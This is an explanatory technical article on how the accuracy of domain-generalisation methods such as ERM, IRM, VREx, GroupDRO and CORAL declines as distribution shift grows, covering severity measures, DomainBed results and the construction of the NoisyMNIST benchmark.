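# How the accuracy of domain-generalisation methods falls as distribution shift grows stronger

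## Measuring accuracy at increasing levels of distribution shift

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning concerned with models that must work under conditions absent from their training data. In image classification, a condition might be the hospital that prepared a tissue slide, the location of a wildlife camera, or the style of a drawing. The data collected or produced under one condition form a *domain*. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) formally defines a domain as a space of possible inputs, a set of labels, and a joint probability distribution over the two. Researchers typically train a model on several related domains and test it on another that was not used in training.

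*In-distribution accuracy* is the share of correct answers on new data from the training domains. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is the same share on data from other domains, and it is usually lower. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the model's average error over all the training data, pooled together. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that ERM works well while training and test data come from the same probability distribution, but can fail severely when the distributions differ, which is called a *distribution shift*. A *domain-generalisation method* is designed to do better than ERM by using the division of the training data into domains. No method can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, so, as Yu and colleagues stress, a claim about generalisation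 has to come with assumptions about the type and degree of shift. The degree is harder to specify than the type.

### What makes one shift stronger than another

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, use the least demanding method. They take one type of shift at a time and give each domain a *severity level*, numbered from mildest to strongest, with 0 for clean data. In their series of noisy handwritten digits, for example, a higher level means more random noise on the pixels. The levels only rank the domains within a series, so the step from level 5 to level 6 need not be as big as the step from 4 to 5, and levels of noise and levels of rotation have no common scale.

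A model's *accuracy curve* plots its accuracy against severity level. The curve's steepness depends partly on how the experimenter spaces the levels. For example, dropping every second level and renumbering the rest makes every curve about twice as steep. It therefore makes sense to compare the steepness of two models' curves on the same series, but little sense to compare a fall in accuracy under noise with one under rotation.

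*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how misleading the second comparison can be. The researchers damaged photographs in ten ways, at five levels each, and tested classifiers that base every decision on a layer of human-readable concepts. For the six types of damage they designed themselves, they tried to make the levels comparable by setting them with two standard measures of similarity between a damaged image and its original. Even so, one classifier that gets 70% of clean photographs right scored 5% at level 5 of Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel) and 47% at level 5 of patch masking, where a block hides 30% of the picture. The two similarity measures also rank these types of damage differently. By peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel, the masked images are slightly further from the originals than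 the noisy ones (11.8 decibels against 13.4, where lower is worse), but by structural similarity they are much closer (0.67 against 0.17).

Similar types of damage can also begin to cause losses at different severity levels. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the web, shows visible losses from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise, the grain that comes from the discrete nature of light. The same setting can also affect images differently, so a severity level describes a whole domain and not each image in it. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of brightening, which makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one.

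*Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) defines the intensity of a shift as the share of the test distribution's support (the range of images it can produce) that lies outside the training distribution's support. Finite sets of images rarely allow this calculation, so Friedman and Chowers use the average distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in the training set as a stand-in.

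### How fast a curve falls

An experiment with clean data and one shifted domain yields two points per model, and Li and colleagues warn that quite different curves can pass through the same two points. Take two invented models that sort handwritten digits into ten classes, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 66 | 58 |
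| Model B | 98 | 97 | 96 | 91 | 66 | 20 |

A and B both start at 98% and score 66% at level 4, so they would look equal in a test on those two domains alone. But A loses eight points at every step, while B loses almost nothing up to level 2 and then 5, 25 and 46 points over the next three steps. B is therefore the better choice if only mild shifts are expected, and A is better if shifts may reach level 5.

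The simplest summary of such a fall is the number of *points lost per level*, but this figure means little without the two levels it is measured between. Models A and B both lose 8 points per level between clean data and level 4, but between levels 4 and 5, A loses 8 points and B loses 46.

The *relative drop* divides the points lost between two levels by the accuracy at the milder one. From level 4 to level 5 it is 8/66, or 12%, for A and 46/66, or 70%, for B. The choice between points and relative drops matters most when models start from different heights. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three networks and a handful of people on photographs in 16 categories, with and without added noise. At a noise width of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the network VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0% and the older AlexNet from 70.0%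 to 19.3%. In points the losses are close, 46 and 51. As relative drops they are 51% and 72%. (The people fell from 80.5% to 75.1%.)

Another measure taken from the curve is the level at which accuracy crosses 50%. Geirhos and colleagues found this point by interpolating linearly between neighbouring levels. Model B's accuracy is 66% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, so it crosses 50% at 4 + 16/46, or about 4.3. Model A does not cross 50% within the series, so we can say only that its crossing lies beyond level 5. This measure shows how much shift a model can tolerate, but not how abruptly its accuracy falls.

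Accuracy at the *worst level* is the lowest point of the curve, 58% for A and 20% for B. Li and colleagues use it in some comparisons to decide which trained models to report. The worst level is normally the strongest one, but models whose training data included strongly shifted images sometimes do worse on milder shifts. Worst-level accuracy also depends on where the series of levels stops. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept a level 5 and set it to be harsh while leaving accuracy above chance.

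### The guessing floor

Accuracy does not normally fall to zero, because a model can be right by chance. A model that guesses at random among ten equally common digits is right 10% of the time, and so is a model that gives the same answer to every picture. With 16 equally common categories, this *guessing floor* is 6.25%. Under heavy noise, two of the three networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested gave the same answer, "bottle", to practically every picture.

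The floor distorts relative drops. On ten digits, a model at 90% can lose 80 points before it is down to guessing, a relative drop of 89%. A model at 20% can lose only 10 points, a relative drop of 50%, and by then it too is guessing. The same 50% could equally describe a fall from 90% to 45%, which leaves a model far better than chance. One remedy is to measure the loss against the accuracy above the floor:

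$$\text{corrected drop} = \frac{a_{\text{mild}} - a_{\text{strong}}}{a_{\text{mild}} - g}$$

where *a* is accuracy at the milder and the stronger level and *g* is the guessing floor. Model B's fall from level 4 to level 5 then comes to 46/56, or 82% instead of 70%, and AlexNet's loss under noise to 80% instead of 72%. The relative drops that Li and colleagues print lack this correction, so they understate the damage, most of all for models that were already weak at the milder level.

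Points lost per level have a related weakness. A model with 12% accuracy on ten digits is already close to the 10% expected from chance, so the next level will lower its accuracy by only a point or two. The tail of its curve is flat because accuracy is near chance, but this can be mistaken for stability.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ranking domains by severity does not show what changes between them. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift, both involving features that do not determine an image's label, such as an aeroplane's colour as opposed to its shape. In *diversity shift*, these features appear in only the training data or only the test data, as when a model is trained on photographs and tested on sketches. In *correlation shift*, they appear in both but are related to the labels differently. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a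 set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label well in training, but the relation reverses in the test data, so a model that relies on colour makes mistakes.

Let *z* stand for the features that do not determine the label, *y* for the label, *p* for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities in the test data. *S* is the set of features that occur in only one of the two, and *T* the set of features that occur in both. Ye and colleagues then define

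$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that are rare in either set from counting for much.

To illustrate the formulas, suppose there are two labels, and half the digits in each set are red and half green. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones carry the first label, and in the test data these shares swap. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8 between training and test. These changes sum to 1.6, which is multiplied by the square-root term, 0.5, to give 0.8. Adding the results for both colours and halving gives a correlation shift of 0.8, while the diversity shift is zero. If the test digits were all blue, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift zero.

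Real images do not come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues have to find them. They train a neural network to tell which of the two sets an image comes from, giving it the correct label as an extra input. To do this, the network must learn features whose frequency, or whose relation to the label, differs between the sets. They then estimate how common these features are in each set by kernel density estimation, which smooths a scatter of sample points into a continuous density. Feature values where the product of the two densities is close to zero count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. They approximate the integrals by random sampling. The estimates depend on what the network learns, though Ye and colleagues found them stable across several network designs. They also concede that other formulas were possible.

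Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured show much of one kind of shift and little of the other. Diversity shift dominates in PACS and OfficeHome, which contain pictures of objects in different styles, in the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, and in the tissue slides of Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, in their version of the face dataset CelebA, and in NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in misleading surroundings. The choice of datasets affects how methods rank, because most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups. Invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that predict the label in the same way across all training domains, reached 60.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ERM, but 81.1% on PACS, compared with 81.5% for ERM. The Colored MNIST figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Ye and colleagues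 used data from the test domain to choose among trained models there.

Experimenters can increase either kind of shift in steps, by adding more of something that the training images lack or by changing how often a misleading colour agrees with the label.

### Severity in earlier benchmarks

Graded test images are not new. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of damage, from noise and blur to fog and heavy compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large standard collection. Each type has five severity levels, which they describe as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". The main score, however, merges the levels. For each type of damage they add up a model's error rates over all five and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, so that harder types do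 not swamp easier ones:

$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. A relative version first subtracts the model's and AlexNet's errors on clean images, so it measures decline instead of overall performance. The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but a relative score of 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell slightly more from its level on clean images.

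Neither score reflects the shape of a curve. The invented models A and B have the same clean error, and each one's error rates at levels 1 to 5 add up to 130, so they would get the same result on both scores. Li and colleagues criticise the ImageNet-C study more generally for not analysing individual levels. Shen and colleagues also object to the five preset values, because they leave parts of the visible range of damage untested. They instead sample settings at random from the full range, plot accuracy against an estimate of the visual information lost, and take the area under the curve. This covers the gaps between levels, but the area is still an average, so a steady decline and a late collapse in accuracy can give the same result.

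Most domain-generalisation research has had no graded levels of shift over which to average accuracy. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses four standard datasets for the variety of their shifts. The domains differ in drawing style in PACS, the source of the photographs in VLCS, style and surroundings in OfficeHome, and camera location in Terra Incognita. None of these forms a graded series; a sketch, for example, is not a stronger version of a painting. Friedman and Chowers note that with real-image collections of this sort, researchers know that the test data differ from the training data, but not how strongly. A method's accuracy on the sketches in PACS is therefore a measurement at a single, unknown distance from the training data.

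## How the compared training methods work

Li and colleagues trained networks with ERM and more than 20 domain-generalisation methods, then tested the networks at each severity level. They took the code for all the domain-generalisation methods from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The methods differ in the quantity they minimise or in what they do to images and features during training.

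### ERM

A classifier *f* gives every label a score, or *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities. Its loss on an image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a probability of 90% costs 0.11 and one of 50% costs 0.69. The *risk* $R_e(f)$ is the average loss on training domain *e*. For *m* training domains of equal size, ERM minimises

$$R_{\text{ERM}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f)$$

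ERM can also work when the distribution shifts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a favourable case, in which the network can represent a classifier that makes no mistakes in any domain. Zero training error is then a sensible aim, though finding the right classifier may take data from many domains. Noisy digits fit this case while they remain legible, because the noise doesn't change which digit an image shows. But many different classifiers are perfect on clean and slightly noisy digits, and the ERM objective doesn't favour those that stay accurate under heavy noise.

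### Penalties on risk

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) treats a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. A direct search would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice they use a penalty:

$$R_{\text{IRM}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}R_e(s \cdot f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2\right]$$

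Here *s* is a number that multiplies all the logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making all the classifier's predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower its loss in that domain. The penalty is therefore zero if the model's overall level of confidence suits every training domain.

In Colored MNIST, this penalty can expose colour as a misleading cue. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. With two labels, the logit is the log-odds of one label against the other, so a classifier that uses only colour would do best with a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first domain and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, and no single value is best in both. Digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. A classifier that uses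 only shape therefore has the same best logit, 1.10, in both domains, and its penalty is zero.

IRM can therefore help only if the misleading features relate to the label differently in different training domains, while the reliable ones relate to it in the same way there and in the test domain. Added noise does not create this situation, because it changes the images but not the rule that links an image to its label. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that any predictor already counts as invariant in such a case, so IRM should not be expected to beat ERM.

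Their own method, *variance risk extrapolation* (VREx), rests on a different assumption: the test domain differs from the training domains in the same way as these differ from each other, only more so. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on clean digits and 0.6 on slightly noisy ones. A straight line through these values reaches 1.0 one step further on. A model with a loss of 0.5 in both domains would stay at 0.5. VREx therefore favours equal losses by adding their variance to the objective, written here in the averaged form that Qiao and Low (2024) give in *Understanding Domain Generalization*:

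$$R_{\text{VREx}}(f) = \bar{R} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(R_e(f) - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the risks. For losses of 0.2 and 0.6 the mean is 0.4, each loss lies 0.2 away from it, and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. With λ = 1 the objective comes to 0.44, and with λ = 100 it comes to 4.40.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO) replaces the average by the worst domain:

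$$R_{\text{GroupDRO}}(f) = \max_{e} R_e(f)$$

In practice, training keeps a weight for each domain, multiplies it at every step by a factor that grows with that domain's loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The objectives rank the two invented models differently (lower is better):

| Losses in the two domains | ERM | VREx, λ = 1 | VREx, λ = 100 | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
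| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ERM selects the uneven model, and GroupDRO selects the even one. VREx selects the uneven model when its penalty weight λ is below 2.5 and the even one when λ is above 2.5.

A strong VREx penalty can even push the loss of the easier domain up. Qiao and Low show that each domain enters the training update with the weight

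$$\frac{1}{m}\left[1 + 2\lambda\left(R_e(f) - \bar{R}\right)\right]$$

For losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 when λ = 1, and −19.5 and 20.5 when λ = 100. The negative weight means that training undoes some of what the network has learned about the easier domain.

The methods also make different assumptions about the test domain. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume for GroupDRO that the test data are a mixture of the training groups, in any proportions. This assumption fails for heavily noisy digits if the training groups contain only clean and slightly noisy ones. VREx extrapolates beyond such mixtures, but the straight line in the example only changes the relative weights of images that already occur in training, and heavily noisy digits practically never occur there. VREx can help with them only if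 the changes that even out the losses under slight noise also make the network less sensitive to noise in general. It also needs training domains that are about equally hard. Krueger and colleagues concede that VREx cannot distinguish a domain that the network has learned badly from one whose labels are inherently unpredictable, and may force equally bad predictions on both.

They also tested versions of Colored MNIST in which the training domains differ both in the make-up of their images and in the link between colour and label. They tried 340 random settings per method at each of several degrees of difference. When the training domains differed strongly, none of the IRM runs did better than chance, while VREx beat chance in 2% to 24% of runs, depending on the version.

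### When both training domains are already fitted

Because the risk penalties are computed from the losses, they shrink as the losses approach zero. If the two losses in the example are divided by 100, to 0.002 and 0.006, their variance falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.04 to 0.000004. With λ = 100, the domains then have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 in the update, as they did earlier with λ = 1, and the gradients being weighted are also tiny. Restoring the weights of −19.5 and 20.5 would require λ = 10,000.

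IRM behaves similarly. For a single image with two possible labels, the formulas of Qiao and Low give a penalty of

$$\lambda\,\varphi^2\left(1 - \sigma(\varphi)\right)^2$$

where φ is the logit in favour of the correct label and σ(φ) the corresponding probability. Leaving λ aside, this is zero at φ = 0, peaks at 0.078 near φ = 1.3, and is down to 0.0002 at φ = 6, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.8%. A strong penalty can hold a network back on the near side of this hump. Once the network is past it, the penalty has almost no effect. GroupDRO has no penalty term to lose, but if every domain has a loss near zero, it hardly matters which one carries the most weight.

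Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and GroupDRO on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and gender. With ordinary settings, both methods reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every group of training images, but only 41.1% on the worst group of test images. The researchers then penalised large network weights so heavily that neither method could fit the training data perfectly. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's was 37.8%. However, a perfect fit does not always remove GroupDRO's advantage. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, GroupDRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and ERM 60.0%, though both had fitted every training image.

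Li and colleagues trained in conditions that favour a near-perfect fit to the training data. Digits are easy to classify, and the training domains in their main experiment were clean or very slightly noisy. They also trained to convergence without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to limit how closely a network fits its data. The risk penalties should therefore be very small by the end of training.

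The penalties still matter because they also act earlier in training, when losses are substantial. Qiao and Low gave a quarter of the training images in Colored MNIST wrong labels and trained for 20,000 steps, four times as long as in their main experiment. A network that memorises every wrong label has zero loss in both domains and so satisfies all the objectives. ERM and GroupDRO moved towards this solution, but IRM and VREx with strong penalties largely avoided it. When noisy digits have correct labels, the network can fit them without memorising errors, so such a penalty has less to prevent. If IRM or VREx produces a different accuracy curve from ERM on these digits, the most likely reasons are a very large λ or a different path early in training.

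### Aligning features across domains

Another group of methods adds a penalty λ*P* to the ERM objective, where *P* measures how far apart the network's features are in different domains. This penalty can stay large even as the losses shrink, because a network can classify every image correctly while its features still differ between noisy and clean images.

*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) matches the mean μ and the covariance matrix *C* of the features. For domains *a* and *b*, up to constant factors,

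$$P_{\text{CORAL}} = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \|C_a - C_b\|_F^2$$

The second term is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The penalty rises if a feature is stronger on average in noisy images, or if two features vary together only in clean ones.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions through a similarity function *k*, usually a sum of bell-shaped curves of different widths. With $z_a$ and $z_b$ for the features of random images from the two domains, and primes for a second, independent draw,

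$$P_{\text{MMD}} = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_a, z_a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_b, z_b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_a, z_b)$$

This measure is zero when images are as similar to those from the other domain as to those from their own. It can detect differences between domains that have the same mean and covariance.

*Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) use a second network, the discriminator *d*, which tries to tell from the features which domain an image came from. If $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's loss, Φ the feature extractor and *w* the classifier, training solves

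$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\left[R_{\text{ERM}}(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda L_{\text{dom}}(d \circ \Phi)\right]$$

The discriminator improves its guesses while the feature extractor changes the features to make guessing harder. Ideally, the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance.

The *contrastive adversarial domain bottleneck* (CAD) has the same aim but needs no separate discriminator. It takes a batch of images and computes what share of each image's similarity to the others falls on images from its own domain:

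$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; e_j = e_i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the domain of image *i*, and τ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate. The penalty grows with $p_i$; one version is the average of −log(1 − $p_i$). With two equally large domains, $p_i$ is about one half when the features mix well and close to 1 when the domains form separate clusters. The conditional version, CondCAD, compares only images with the same label, so it pushes clean 3s to resemble noisy 3s without trying to mix 3s with 8s.

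Critics of alignment have mostly objected that it can force domains to match where they should differ. Krueger and colleagues note that matching features across domains forces the same mix of predicted labels on each, which is a mistake if the true mix differs. Arjovsky and colleagues add that even a perfectly reliable feature may be more common in one domain than in another. These objections matter little for the noisy digits, because Li and colleagues made all the test levels from the same original images. Extrapolation is a greater difficulty, because features that match between clean and slightly noisy digits may not match under heavy noise, and there is no way to check this from the training data.

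### Adding an information bottleneck to IRM

*IB-IRM* combines the IRM penalty with pressure to keep the features simple. In theory the added quantity is the entropy of the features, a measure of how much information they carry. In practice it is their variance:

$$R_{\text{IB-IRM}} = R_{\text{IRM}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}(z_k)$$

for *K* features and a weight γ. The idea is to remove surplus information. If shape is enough to identify every digit, a network that also encodes colour pays for it without classifying any better. This helps when the features that survive are the ones that remain reliable in the test domain. But the training data may offer a fragile feature that is simpler than a robust one, and the bottleneck would then favour the fragile feature.

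A network can also reduce the variance term without changing any prediction, by dividing all its features by 10 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 10. This cuts the variance by a factor of 100. The same rescaling shrinks CORAL's penalty, and without weight decay nothing discourages the larger classifier weights.

### Changing the data or the learning dynamics

*Inter-domain Mixup* trains on blends of images from different domains. It draws a random share *t* between 0 and 1 and forms

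$$\tilde{x} = t\,x_i + (1 - t)\,x_j$$

The loss is then

$$t\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) + (1 - t)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_j)$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on one image. If a blend is 70% a clean 3 and 30% a noisy 8, the answer "3" counts for 0.7 of the loss and "8" for 0.3. Mixup should help if the test images lie between the training domains, or if they call for predictions that change gradually from one image to another. A blend never contains stronger noise than its noisier parent. It does, however, fade both digits and lay one over the other, which might train the network to cope with cluttered images.

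*Spectral decoupling* (SD) penalises large logits. In the two-label case the loss on one image becomes

$$\log(1 + e^{-\varphi}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\varphi^2$$

SD is designed to counter *gradient starvation*. When an easy feature is enough to make a network confident, the loss is nearly flat, which leaves little gradient for learning other features. At φ = 6, for example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit has a magnitude of only 0.0025. SD adds a penalty that, unlike the risk penalties, grows as the network becomes more confident. With λ = 0.1, the logit settles near 1.6, where the network gives the correct label a probability of about 84%. The gradient, excluding the penalty, still has a magnitude of 0.16 there, so the network can keep learning other useful features. SD helps if those features remain more predictive in the test domain than the easy one.

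*Representation self-challenging* (RSC) removes the features on which the network currently relies most. It first computes how strongly each feature affects the correct label's logit:

$$g_k = \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial z_k}$$

RSC then sets the features with the largest $g_k$, say the top third, to zero and trains the network to classify the image from the rest. In the full procedure, it does this only for the images in a batch whose predictions worsen most when these features are removed. The method can help if an image contains several cues to its label and the test shift destroys the dominant one. If noise damages all the cues equally, the network has no better-preserved cue to use instead.

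Neither SD nor RSC uses domain labels. Li and colleagues classify them as domain-generalisation methods, but both could be applied to a single pooled dataset. Any advantage they have over ERM therefore does not show whether domain labels are useful.

### Comparison with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier studies had compared methods under different conditions. They tested nine methods, including ERM, on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. These are the accuracies in per cent for the methods described above, with models chosen by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. DomainNet is a large collection of photographs and drawings.

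| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MMD | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| GroupDRO | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

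CORAL's mean accuracy is 0.2 points higher than ERM's, and no method beat ERM's mean by more than a point under any of three rules for choosing models. Some differences on individual datasets are larger. GroupDRO's mean is 1.5 points below ERM's, and DomainNet accounts for about 1.1 of those points. On Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, all the methods score almost the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did well because of a larger network, varied image augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledged that other methods might still beat it. Krueger and colleagues later ran VREx on four of the datasets. It scored 0.1 to 0.5 points above ERM on three and 0.8 below on OfficeHome.

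One DomainBed dataset, Rotated MNIST, does have ordered domains, which are six rotation angles from 0° to 75°. Each angle serves in turn as the test domain while the network trains on the other five. ERM scored about 99% at the four inner angles, which have training angles on both sides, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°, where the network had to extrapolate.

Later comparisons have mostly agreed with DomainBed. Qiao and Low added wrong labels to real photographs. They expected IRM and VREx's resistance to memorisation to improve accuracy, but it rarely did. On OfficeHome with 10% wrong labels, Mixup scored 63.9%, ERM 62.2%, GroupDRO 61.3%, IRM 61.2% and VREx 60.6%.

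In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare methods for models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their results varied by task. The best method led ERM by one point in sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%), eight points in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%), and five points in recognising kitchen activities from video, sound and motion. The best method also differed between tasks. One called MBCD came first on kitchen activities with some combinations of inputs and last on motor faults.

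For still images, *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* reports 384 training runs on four of the DomainBed datasets. Its new method rescales features by learned factors and pulls the domains' average features together, much as the first term of CORAL does. The method scored lower than ERM on all four datasets, by 1.6 points on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but the chosen test could not reach the usual threshold with only four datasets. A coding error had also disabled one term of the new objective. Neither 2026 study includes VREx, CORAL or the other specialised methods described above, so both provide only indirect evidence about those methods. The ERM baseline has changed little since 2020. With a network of the same design as then, it scored 85.9% on PACS and 47.1% on Terra Incognita, within 0.2 points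 of the DomainBed figures, and on OfficeHome it scored 2.7 points higher than the DomainBed figure.

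## Noisy digits: accuracy level by level

In the DomainBed comparison, methods differed on average by only a percentage point or two. Li and colleagues studied how accuracy changes as the test data move further from the training data. Developers often have plenty of data under mild shifts but very little under strong ones, so they need to know how far good results under mild shifts carry over to strong ones. The main experiment uses NoisyMNIST, eleven versions of the MNIST handwritten digits with increasing random noise. The methods are nearly tied on clean digits, but five noise levels up, their accuracy ranges from 21% to 65%.

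### Construction of NoisyMNIST

MNIST consists of small greyscale images of white digits on a black background, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At severity level *d*, Li and colleagues add to every pixel a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.08*d*, so σ is 0.08 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 10. They then set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. All the test domains use the same 10,000 original images, so a fall in accuracy from one level to the next cannot come from a harder set of digits.

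Clipping has a side effect. On a black pixel, half of the random numbers are negative, and clipping turns these back into 0. The positive ones stay, so the background gets brighter on average. With φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability, the mean brightness of a pixel that was originally black is

$$\sigma\left[\varphi(0) - \varphi(1/\sigma)\right] + 1 - \Phi(1/\sigma)$$

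The last two terms account for the pixels clipped to 1. At level 10, the formula gives an average background brightness of 0.173 + 0.106, or about 0.28. Half of the background pixels are pure black, about a tenth are pure white, and the rest lie in between. By symmetry, the white strokes lose as much brightness as the background gains, and drop to an average of 0.72.

| Level | σ | Mean of black pixels | Mean of white pixels | Contrast (difference) | Spread of pixels after clipping | Contrast ÷ spread |
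|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.2 |

So the images not only become grainier but also get a grey background and lose more than half of their contrast. In the main experiment, no training domain had an average background brightness above 0.03. When a network fails at level 8, the cause may therefore be the grain, the greyness, or both. A control series with the same loss of contrast but no noise would help to separate them. Li and colleagues normalise their data by its own brightness statistics, which would offset the overall brightening only if they computed these statistics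 separately for each level. The normalisation would not reverse the change shown in the last column of the table.

That column also suggests that the digits remain recognisable at higher noise levels than one might expect. At level 5, a white pixel is on average three standard deviations brighter than a black one, yet ERM classifies only 22% of the digits correctly. Even at level 10, averaging nine neighbouring pixels of a stroke cuts the standard deviation to a third, which makes the stroke 3.6 standard deviations brighter than an equally large patch of background. Low accuracy at the middle levels is therefore due more to what the networks learned than to missing information.

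### Training on the two mildest levels

The networks trained only on levels 0 and 1. Li and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images evenly between the two levels, so no image appears both clean and noisy. They held back a fifth of each half for validation. Each network is small by current standards, with four convolutional layers and about 370,000 parameters. It started from random weights and trained on batches of 32 clean and 32 noisy digits for up to 5,000 steps, or almost seven passes through the data.

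Li and colleagues trained this network with ERM and 27 domain-generalisation methods, 20 times each. Each run used a new random initialisation and new random values for any settings specific to the method, such as the weight of a penalty. ERM has no such settings, and the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout were all fixed, so its 20 networks should differ only because of their random initial weights and the random sampling of images.

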